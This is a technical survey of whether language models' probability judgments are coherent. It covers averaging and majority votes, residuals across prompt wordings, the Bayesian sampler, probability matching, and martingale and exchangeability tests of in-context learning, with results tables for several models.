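Statisticians call averaging several probability distributions *linear pooling*. If every distribution is coherent, the pooled one is too. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, explain this with a result about possible states of the world. For the three claims that tomorrow will be warm, that it will be rainy, and that it will be both, only four combinations of truth values are possible. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Probabilities for the three claims are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of these four combinations.

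For example, a forecast of 0.6 for warm, 0.5 for rainy and 0.3 for both is coherent because it implies probabilities of 0.3 for warm and rainy, 0.3 for warm and dry, 0.2 for cool and rainy, and 0.2 for cool and dry, which add up to 1. Averaging several coherent forecasts gives four probabilities that are also non-negative and add up to 1, so the average is coherent too.

Averaged answers can be coherent even when the samples disagree. Suppose half of a model's runs give a probability of 1 that tomorrow will be warm and rainy, and the other half give a probability of 1 that it will be neither. The averages are then 0.5 for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", which is coherent. The averages are coherent because each run is, even though no run gives a probability of 0.5 for any of these claims.

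Averaging can also make unrelated events look connected. Suppose a model forecasts whether two unrelated startups will succeed. In optimistic runs it gives each a 0.9 chance of success, and so a 0.81 chance that both succeed. In pessimistic runs it gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the two kinds of run are equally common, the averages are 0.5 for each startup and 0.41 for both. For unrelated startups with a 0.5 chance each, the chance that both succeed would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The averages therefore imply that one startup's success makes the other's much more likely, although no run treats them as connected. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits Laddaga (1977) and Lehrer and Wagner (1983) with observing that this kind of averaging, called linear pooling, fails to preserve independence. *Combining Evidence* (2022) notes that independence is preserved when every source gives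 the same probability to one of the two events.

The same numbers show why averaging and Bayesian updating can conflict, a problem Dalkey pointed out in 1975. Suppose the first startup succeeds. In every run, the two startups' outcomes are independent, so the average for the second stays at 0.5. But applying Bayes's rule to the averaged probabilities gives 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. The two procedures differ because Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the runs that gave the first startup a 0.9 probability of success rather than 0.1. They agree if all the runs gave the same probability to the event that occurred, since the weights then stay the same. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, linear pooling is the only method that always agrees with Bayesian updating in this special case.

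Averaging can therefore create a violation as well as hide one. A researcher might ask for each of these probabilities in separate calls and average the answers. The second startup's chance of success, given that the first succeeds, would average 0.5, but the other averages imply 0.82, so the averages would break a rule of probability that every run obeys. This can happen with rules that multiply probabilities, but not with rules that only add them, such as the rule for a claim and its negation.

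### Majority votes and the discursive dilemma

Researchers often report the most common answer instead of the average, which creates a further problem. Suppose we sample a model three times, each time asking it to judge two claims, p and q, and their conjunction.

| Sample | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
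| Share answering "true" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. The shares of samples that affirm each claim are coherent, because they fit a probability distribution that gives equal weight to three of the four possible combinations of truth values. They are only just coherent, since two claims that each have a probability of 2/3 must both be true with a probability of at least 1/3, and the share here is exactly that minimum.

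This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. In the version in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), one majority finds that there was a valid contract and another that the defendant broke it. Breaking a valid contract makes the defendant liable, but a majority finds the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in 1986, and List and Pettit treated it mathematically in 2002. As *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) explains, List and Pettit saw a choice between voting on the premises to deduce the verdict and voting on the verdict directly. The two procedures may lead to opposite results. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that the cycles Condorcet found in majority votes over preferences have the same source.

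Because of this dilemma, researchers can't infer from contradictory majority answers that a language model contradicts itself in any single run, or that its probabilities are incoherent. Someone who coherently assigns probabilities of 2/3 to p, 2/3 to q and 1/3 to their conjunction would give the same contradictory answers if they affirmed only what they thought more likely than not. The contradiction would come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

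### Measuring what remains across wordings

Persistent incoherence is easy to define but harder to measure, because researchers have only a few noisy answers to each question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates the two using the law of total probability. According to this law, the probability of an event X must match the probabilities of X under each possible state of some unknown fact z, weighted by how likely those states are:

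P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X given z)

In one example, a model reads newspaper reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with each newspaper's track record. The chance that one newspaper, the *Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked models for all these probabilities in separate calls, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

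The *residual* is the gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers. Potash measured it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some prompts gave every relevant number, while others only said, for example, that careful sources were "almost always" correct. To separate the two kinds of error, Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". In the model behind the analysis, the residual for case i and wording k is

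rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here μᵢ is the part that stays the same across wordings, and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². Potash estimates σ² from how much the three residuals for each case differ, averaged over all n cases. The average of three residuals still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3, so the persistent part is

√( (1/n) Σ r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3 )

where r̄ᵢ is the average residual for case i. If the quantity under the root is negative, the estimate is zero. Without the correction, a model whose answers merely varied would appear to have persistent incoherence.

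| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

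The mean residual covers all 90 shared items of this kind and ignores sign. The other two measures cover 83 cases and give extra weight to large violations. DeepSeek's persistent part can therefore exceed its mean residual, because DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most items and far off on a few.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, 0.26, and similar noise. But GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, with a persistent part of 0.11, while Gemini's scatter around nonzero values, with a persistent part of 0.28. If these estimates are right and further wordings behave like the first three, averaging over 100 wordings would reduce GLM's typical residual from 0.54 to 0.12, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.28. These figures also give extra weight to large violations. The intervals for the two persistent parts overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the models differ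 in this way.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed from the implied ones by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash detected a small persistent part for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the intervals for Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku also exclude zero. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its interval reaches 0.14, so Opus could be less coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

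In most models, the persistent violations varied from item to item and had little common direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't remove them. They were largest where the model had to infer several linked claims from verbal descriptions. Gemini's mean residual was 0.64 on those questions and almost zero on questions that only required a calculation with given numbers. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

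Less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate. Potash could calculate the correct probability for every question, and in all seven models larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of at most 0.1. Part of this link is unavoidable, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But you can't tell from the residual which figure is wrong. In the most incoherent cases, the implied figure was more accurate 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

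Two features of the design limit what the persistent part shows about belief. First, Potash asked each wording only once, so the "rewording noise" includes variation that would appear even if a model answered the same prompt twice. Second, the probabilities came from separate calls, and because the law multiplies probabilities, this can produce a persistent violation even if every run has coherent views. Suppose half of a model's runs give z a probability of 0.9, and give X a probability of 0.9 if z is true and 0.1 if it is false. The other half give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for the same three probabilities. Both kinds of run imply a probability of 0.82 for X, but each of the three probabilities averages 0.5, which implies 0.5 for X. Such a pattern seems unlikely when a question supplies all the numbers, but it is harder to rule out when the model has to interpret words.

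### Repeating the same request

Two studies from September 2026 compare incoherence with the variation between answers to identical requests. Both tested Jev, a *decision model* from the company TypeSafe. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

Li and colleagues asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B the same questions about labels and their negations. The probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. From the differences between repeated requests, the researchers estimated that noise alone would produce a gap of only 0.013. Averaging two repeats reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.063. Qwen's token probabilities had a gap of 0.293, far above the noise level of 0.006 that the researchers measured on 20 of the items.

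Much of Jev's incoherence was a consistent tendency to say yes. Its separate probabilities for an item's three labels, which should add up to 1, added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Averaging over items can't remove a tendency like this. Qwen's stated probabilities were off by 0.122 on average, but by only 0.054 when overshoots and undershoots offset each other. Averaging over items would therefore remove more than half of Qwen's incoherence, though each item would be as inconsistent as before.

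The comparison with repeats doesn't rule out an effect of wording. Li and colleagues used one phrasing for each negation. When they described the same possibility as "either of the other two labels", Jev's probability changed by 0.060 on average, which is about as large as the incoherence.

In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested whether the probabilities Jev gave to broad categories matched the totals for the narrower labels inside them. Across three sets of questions and requests, 22% to 35% of the probability would have had to move to another category for the two to agree. When Joy repeated identical requests on a smaller sample, only 2% to 4% of the probability moved between the narrow labels, so random variation explains little of the mismatch.

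Some of the inconsistency that remains after averaging may come from how the model understands the categories. Given a request for help with paying an electricity bill, Jev put all its probability on the correct narrow label, "pay bill". The dataset puts that label under banking. When Joy asked for the broad category, though, Jev favoured "utility" and gave banking zero. An electricity bill is also a utility bill, so the two answers conflict only if Jev groups the labels as the dataset does.

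## Single answers as draws from a belief

Contradictory samples do not by themselves rule out a coherent belief. A system might give a probability of 0.7 to a bridge opening this year and answer each yes-or-no question about it with a random draw from that probability. It would then say "yes" in about 70% of samples and "no" in about 30%, even though it held a single, uncertain opinion throughout.

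If each answer is an independent draw from the model's belief, contradictions should be common where the model is unsure and rare where it is nearly certain. When the model gives a claim probability p, two answers should disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99.

Treating answers as draws from a belief explains scattered yeses and noes more easily than scattered probabilities. A system that believes a claim with probability 0.7 and can report that number should write 0.7 every time. If it writes 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in the next, the explanation works only if the system has to estimate the number from a few new draws each time. Psychologists have proposed both that people's answers are draws from a belief and that people estimate probabilities from a few draws.

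### Probability matching

*Probability matching* means choosing each option in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Suppose a participant has to guess whether a light will come on at the left or the right, and it comes on at random, on the left in 70% of trials. A participant who always guesses left is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses left on a random 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). People often match in experiments like this, although it makes them less accurate.

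A system that always gives the likelier answer will answer "yes" every time, whether its probability for "yes" is 0.51 or 0.99, while a matching system will answer "yes" 51% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. So we can read a sample frequency as a degree of belief only if the system matches.

Language models have a reason to match the frequencies of answers in their training text, but that reason need not involve belief. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. If 70% of texts that begin a certain way continue with "yes", the model scores best on average by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. Those texts may come from writers who were all certain, 70% of them of "yes" and 30% of the other answer. The model's 0.7 would then reflect how often people write "yes", even though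 none of them was 70% confident in it.

### Pooled predictions of everyday quantities

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) began the debate about humans with *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They asked 350 undergraduates to predict quantities such as life spans and films' box-office takings from partial information. For instance, they asked some students how long an 18-year-old man would live. Each student saw one starting value for each quantity, and different students saw different values.

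The researchers compared the median answers with Bayesian predictions based on real data. If something has lasted a time t so far, the probability that it will last a total time T is

p(T | t) ∝ p(T) / T, for T ≥ t

Here p(T) is how common each total is in the world. The division by T comes from assuming that the observer comes across the thing at a random point in its duration. The Bayesian prediction is the median of this distribution, the total that the thing has an even chance of exceeding.

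Different quantities need different prediction rules. If p(T) is proportional to T^(−γ), as is roughly true of film takings, the chance that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives a prediction of 2^(1/γ) times the current value. With γ = 2, a film that has taken $10 million should end at about $14 million, and one that has taken $100 million at about $141 million. Life spans cluster around an average, so the predicted life span should be nearly the same for a child and a man of 40, then rise at older ages to stay just above the man's current age. The students' median answers followed the right rule for most of the quantities. For the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, their predictions had the right shape but were too long.

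Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei objected in "Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?" (2008) that these were averages over many students. They proposed that each person remembers only a few cases and predicts the smallest one above the current value, or guesses a little above that value if no remembered case is large enough. A student who remembers men who died at 71 and 88 would predict 71 for an 18-year-old and 88 for a 75-year-old. Another, who remembers deaths at 64 and 80, would predict those ages for the same two men. Neither knows much about life spans, but across many students the median prediction changes smoothly with age. Two remembered cases per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy. The spread of the students' answers also fitted small memories better than full knowledge of the distributions.

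To tell the two accounts apart, researchers needed many answers from the same person. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) collected them through iterated learning, which uses a person's answer on one trial to generate the next question. In a simple version, if someone predicts that a film will earn $90 million in total, the next question is about a film that has so far earned a random amount below $90 million.

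The two accounts imply very different sequences of predictions. Suppose someone remembers only films that made $30 million and $90 million. After they predict $90 million, the next question may be about a film that has taken $20 million so far, and they will predict $30 million. Every later film will then have taken less than $30 million, so they will keep predicting $30 million. If someone instead answers with draws from a Bayesian posterior (the distribution after taking the evidence into account), their predictions keep changing, and in the long run the frequencies of those predictions match the distribution of totals they had in mind from the start. The results were inconsistent with the few-cases model, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals know a good deal about these distributions.

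*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work that has since used iterated learning to recover language models' prior assumptions about causal relationships and about speculative events such as the development of superhuman AI. But the procedure recovers those assumptions only if the model answers with draws from its posterior, so it can't also serve as evidence that the model does so.

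### Two guesses from one person

In "Measuring the Crowd Within" (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses had about 6.5% less error than the first guess when the second came immediately, and about 16% less when it came three weeks later.

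The squared-error identity doesn't guarantee this improvement, because it compares the average's error with the mean error of both guesses, and the first guess was usually better than the second. So the second guess must have contained some information that the first lacked. Vul and Pashler took this as evidence that people hold a distribution of possible answers and draw from it when they guess. But averaging would also help someone who has a single fixed estimate and misreports it by a random amount each time.

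Each person's two guesses shared most of their error. An immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed one about a third as much. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that language models' repeated guesses also share most of their error. Memory can't be the reason for the models, because nothing carries over between separate calls.

In "One and Done?" (2014), Vul, Noah Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that answering from a single draw can be the best use of limited time, even though more draws would be more accurate. In a choice between two options, suppose the better one's chance of being right is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50% and 100%. Someone who knows the exact chances is right 75% of the time. Answering from a single draw is right 66.7% of the time, and going with the majority of three draws is right 70% of the time.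 If each draw takes one second and acting on the choice takes ten, one draw yields about 3.6 correct choices a minute, three draws yield 3.2, and guessing without any draws yields 3.0.

This defence doesn't apply to a model's one-word answers. The model has already computed the probability of every candidate token by the time the software draws one, so picking the most likely token would take no longer. The defence applies better to answers that follow written reasoning, because each sample then requires a new piece of reasoning, and finding the most common answer takes many samples.

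### The Bayesian sampler

The *Bayesian sampler* extends the idea to stated probabilities. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed it in 2020 to explain why people's probability judgments break the rules of probability. A person who has to judge how likely rain is brings N instances to mind and counts the number x in which it rains. With so few instances, the raw share x/N is unreliable, so the person combines it with a mild prior assumption that pulls the answer towards 0.5, and reports

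(x + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, seven rainy instances lead to an answer of 0.8 and five to an answer of 0.6. If θ is the underlying probability that an instance is rainy, the answers have

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)  and  variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

The pull towards 0.5 makes even averaged answers incoherent. The table uses the same N and β for two events, A and B.

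| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B without A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The underlying probabilities are coherent, since 0.50 and 0.20 add up to 0.70. The average answers for the two parts add up to 0.76, while the average for the whole is 0.66. The gap of 0.10 equals β/(N + 2β), and averaging more answers does not remove it. A violation that remains after averaging may therefore come from how a system reports coherent probabilities. The average answers for a claim and its negation still add up to exactly 1, because the pull toward 0.50 raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

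The variance formula also implies that repeated answers should vary most when θ is near 0.5 and least when it is near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against the mean should be an upside-down U. With the numbers above, the standard deviation is 0.14 when θ is 0.5 and 0.06 when it is 0.95.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for both signatures in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the English weather and half about politics, and asked separately for the probabilities of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". They then combined these answers in sums and differences that should equal zero. When a formula added as many probabilities as it subtracted, the result was close to zero on average. With one extra added term the result was positive, and with two it was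 about twice as large, as in people. When they repeated each question five times at a temperature of 1, the variance also followed the upside-down U. The larger models were more coherent and varied less.

These patterns are weaker evidence for draws from a belief than they may seem. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so the spread has to shrink as the average nears 0 or 1, whatever produces the answers. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have a rival account, in which people sometimes misread the instances they bring to mind, and it predicts the same violations. Zhu and Griffiths say that the models' answers do not clearly favour either account. They also point out that a system that answered 0.5 to everything would break the rules in the same pattern.

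The models' answers were only slightly less incoherent at a temperature of 0 than at 1. So if models do something like counting instances, they must do it in the calculation that precedes each random draw of a token, and the draws themselves aren't the instances. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict text leads it to make Bayesian inferences implicitly. Their derivation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they admit may not hold for individual tokens.

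Those models are now several generations old, and the most coherent models in Potash's tests came close to obeying the rules of probability. The Bayesian sampler also only partly explains some recent errors. It predicts Li and colleagues' finding that Jev's probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to more than 1. But a prior that pulls equally from both sides can't explain why Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation persistently failed to add up to 1.

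### Comparing frequencies with stated probabilities

The simplest alternative to a system that draws its answers from a belief is one that has a single preferred answer and sometimes fails to give it. Both produce scattered answers, but those answers change in different ways when the probability changes.

| Test | Draws from a belief | One preferred answer plus constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" is 0.7 | "Yes" in about 70% of samples | "Yes" in most samples, at a rate set by the noise |
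| Probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6 | Rate falls to about 60% | Rate stays the same |
| Probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | Rate falls to about 40% | Rate drops suddenly, from mostly "yes" to mostly "no" |
| Options appear in another order | Rate stays the same | Rate may change |

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of models' token probabilities with their stated answers in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* They gave open models unfinished text about a fair die, ending "The die lands on face", and measured the token probabilities of the possible numbers. They also asked multiple-choice questions about the same probabilities. The larger models almost always stated that each face of a single die was equally likely, yet their token probabilities favoured face 1. When told that a die had landed on an even face, models gave odd faces almost no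 token probability, but several nearly always chose the wrong multiple-choice answer. So neither measure was consistently the better guide to what a model had taken from the text.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the match more directly, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They told it to answer A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls, and when they reversed the probabilities, it switched to B. This is how a system would behave if it reported the likelier answer instead of drawing from the distribution. Yet when they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

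Raising the temperature couldn't have fixed this. On some targets, the scores of the top two tokens differed by 14. By the softmax formula, a 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

The researchers measured errors by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. Across five targets, GPT-4o's samples were off by 0.43 to 0.52 on average, depending on the prompt, and its descriptions by 0.03. Telling the model to reason step by step or follow a sampling procedure hardly helped, because such a procedure needs a random number and the model couldn't produce one. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

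Favourite numbers like these suggest that sample frequencies also depend on how common an answer is in text. Ku and colleagues report a related effect in counting, a task that involves no chance. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

More recent models fail in the same way. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, researchers told three Gemini models, the newest of them Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. If the models had done this, an attacker who knew the odds would have succeeded 75% of the time. Instead, they inspected some servers so rarely that an attacker who picked the least-inspected one would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. The models have more trouble producing randomness than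 understanding the distribution. When the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, all but the smallest models converted it correctly into a random choice from a list.

The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant seems to make matching worse. Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error grew at each stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further pretraining on other text, mainly code, did not have this effect. This pattern fits the aims of the two kinds of training, since pretraining rewards matching and the later stages reward good answers. It also means that a chat model's sample frequencies are a poorer guide to its probabilities than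 those of the pretrained model behind it.

One exception is the tuned Llama model, which came within two percentage points of a 70/30 target, closer than its pretrained version. But it gave one side of a fair coin about 91% of the time, so the close match may have been luck.

All of these tests give the model a distribution to imitate, whereas the reply about beliefs concerns the model's own uncertainty. Survey questions come somewhat closer to testing this, because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 American opinion questions as 100 different personas. The total variation distance between the pooled answers and real survey results was 0.46. It was 0.22 when they asked the model once per question, without personas, for the distribution of the public's answers.

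They also asked the same persona the same question 50 times, for 100 combinations of persona and question. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. The answers therefore carry little information about how likely the model takes each opinion to be for that kind of person. The repetition isn't a fault in itself, since a real respondent with a settled opinion would also give the same answer every time.

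*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests on predicting human behaviour, found that models whose simulated answers resembled the human distribution also tended to describe that distribution well. Most general-purpose models described the distribution more accurately than they simulated it. Models trained specifically to imitate people's behaviour tended to be better at simulating. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on simulated distributions and last on described ones.

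For today's chat models, the evidence goes against treating scattered answers as draws from a coherent belief. A model may still have a coherent belief and express it when asked for a probability, but its stated probabilities need checking too. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that could usually name the type of distribution in a prompt and its parameters. But for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a token probability of 67.8%. When asked to write out the probability of every outcome, it also got those probabilities badly wrong.

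Arabi and colleagues then trained the model to match the target frequencies. They generated 64 answers at a time and rewarded each one according to how far its outcome fell short of the target frequency among the others. The model's probability of heads for the same coin fell to 4.1%, which was still eight times too high. On other prompts that stated the probabilities of survey answers or of drawing coloured balls from an urn, training removed 80% to 92% of the error. When the model had to infer the probabilities from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, training removed 56% to 69%. Sample frequencies can therefore match probabilities because researchers rewarded the match. In a model trained this way, those frequencies would be evidence of how it answers ordinary factual questions only if the matching carried over to questions that don't ask for a random draw.

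## Whether models predict like Bayesians on average

If a prompt lists some tosses of a coin without stating the coin's bias, a model has to infer the bias to predict the next toss. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which means that the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. For simple problems like this, researchers can calculate what a Bayesian would predict and compare the model's probabilities with those predictions.

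### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads at an unknown rate θ, and that before the first toss every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a *uniform prior*). The coin then lands heads seven times in ten. Bayes's rule gives more weight to rates that make this result likely, such as 0.7, and less to the others. The *posterior predictive distribution* is the forecast that follows for the next toss. It averages over all the possible rates, using those weights:

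p(heads | data) = ∫ θ · p(θ | data) dθ

With a uniform prior and k heads in n tosses, the integral equals (k + 1)/(n + 2), which *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) also uses as a benchmark for language models. Here it gives 8/12, or 2/3, slightly below the observed 70% because the prior has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail.

A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it has the same probability. Seven heads followed by three tails carry the same information about the coin as three tails followed by seven heads, so the forecast for heads should be 2/3 in both cases. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose forecasts treat an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable predicts exactly as if they had a prior over hidden rates and updated it by Bayes's rule. If a model's forecasts depend on the order of the tosses, no such prior can reproduce them.

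The *martingale property* means that the expected value of a future forecast equals the present one. A forecaster who expected the next toss to raise their forecast, on average, would already have reason to raise it. For this coin, the present forecast of heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 9/13, or about 0.69, and a tail would lower it to 8/13, or about 0.62. Since a head has probability 2/3 and a tail 1/3, the expected forecast is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

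Exchangeable forecasts always have the martingale property, but some forecasts have it without being exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might start with a 0.5 probability of heads, then move a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected change is always zero. But the forecasts aren't exchangeable, because they depend on the order of the flips: the probability is 0.495 after a head then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail then a head. A model that fails a martingale test therefore can't be a Bayesian with exchangeable forecasts, but passing the test doesn't show that it is one.

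### Forecasts that drift

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence against Bayesian in-context learning. It describes a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients, in which a model sees the results for 50 and generates the rest. The generated results add no information, so they should not change the model's forecast for any given patient on average. If they do, the model is in effect treating results it made up as evidence.

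They tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. Each prompt described how the data arose and listed up to 100 observations, which were tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers scattered around a fixed mean, or short records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The models continued each list many times (usually 200). They then compared the first half of the continuations with the second half, and checked whether the difference fell within the range that a Bayesian program produced in the same way.

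After 50 coin tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the Bayesian range, although GPT-4's did not for two of the three coins. Continuations of 100 tosses fell outside it more often. On lists of numbers with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the prompt supplied more tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3 also did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the coin tests, perhaps because the later models were trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues found that such training makes models worse at matching probabilities, which is consistent with this explanation.

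Some failures in long continuations may be occasional slips. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. The researchers therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers.

Averaging over the order of the observations does not make these models' predictions coherent. In their martingale tests, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observations before each continuation and then averaged the results. The predictions still drifted, so the drift was persistent incoherence rather than sampling noise.

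More recent models drift in a similar way when they reason at length. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o then scored how strongly the reasoning favoured a claim at each stage. If reasoning has the martingale property, the score at one stage should not predict the direction of the next change. But in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and topic, higher scores tended to rise further.

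The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, the expected change at each step is 0.03 higher for a claim at 0.8 than for one at 0.5. Random errors in GPT-4o's scores can't easily explain the positive slopes, because an overestimate would tend to be followed by a fall. The forecasts were also less accurate where the scores were more predictable.

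*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports a more favourable result, that models updated on biased coin flips roughly as Bayes's rule requires but started from poor priors. A poor prior doesn't make a forecaster incoherent. If the prior counts as 16 extra heads and 4 extra tails, the forecast probability of heads after seven heads in ten flips is 23/30, or about 0.77. This is far from the 2/3 that a uniform prior would give, but the forecaster has updated correctly.

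### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail exchangeability and ask how much the failures reduce predictive accuracy. They measure accuracy by *log loss*, which is −log₂ q bits if the forecaster gave probability q to what then happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for a probability of 1/4.

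Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is b and the model's is q. If heads really does come up with probability b, the model's expected extra loss is

D(b‖q) = b · log₂(b/q) + (1 − b) · log₂((1 − b)/(1 − q))

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when q equals b and positive otherwise. Now let q_g be the model's forecast when it reads the examples in order g, and let q̄ be the average of its forecasts over all the orders considered. Chlon and colleagues show that

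average of D(b‖q_g) = D(b‖q̄) + J

The left-hand side is the expected extra loss from using one order chosen at random. D(b‖q̄) is the extra loss that remains after averaging the forecasts. J, the *order-averaging gain*, is the part that averaging removes, and it is zero if the order makes no difference.

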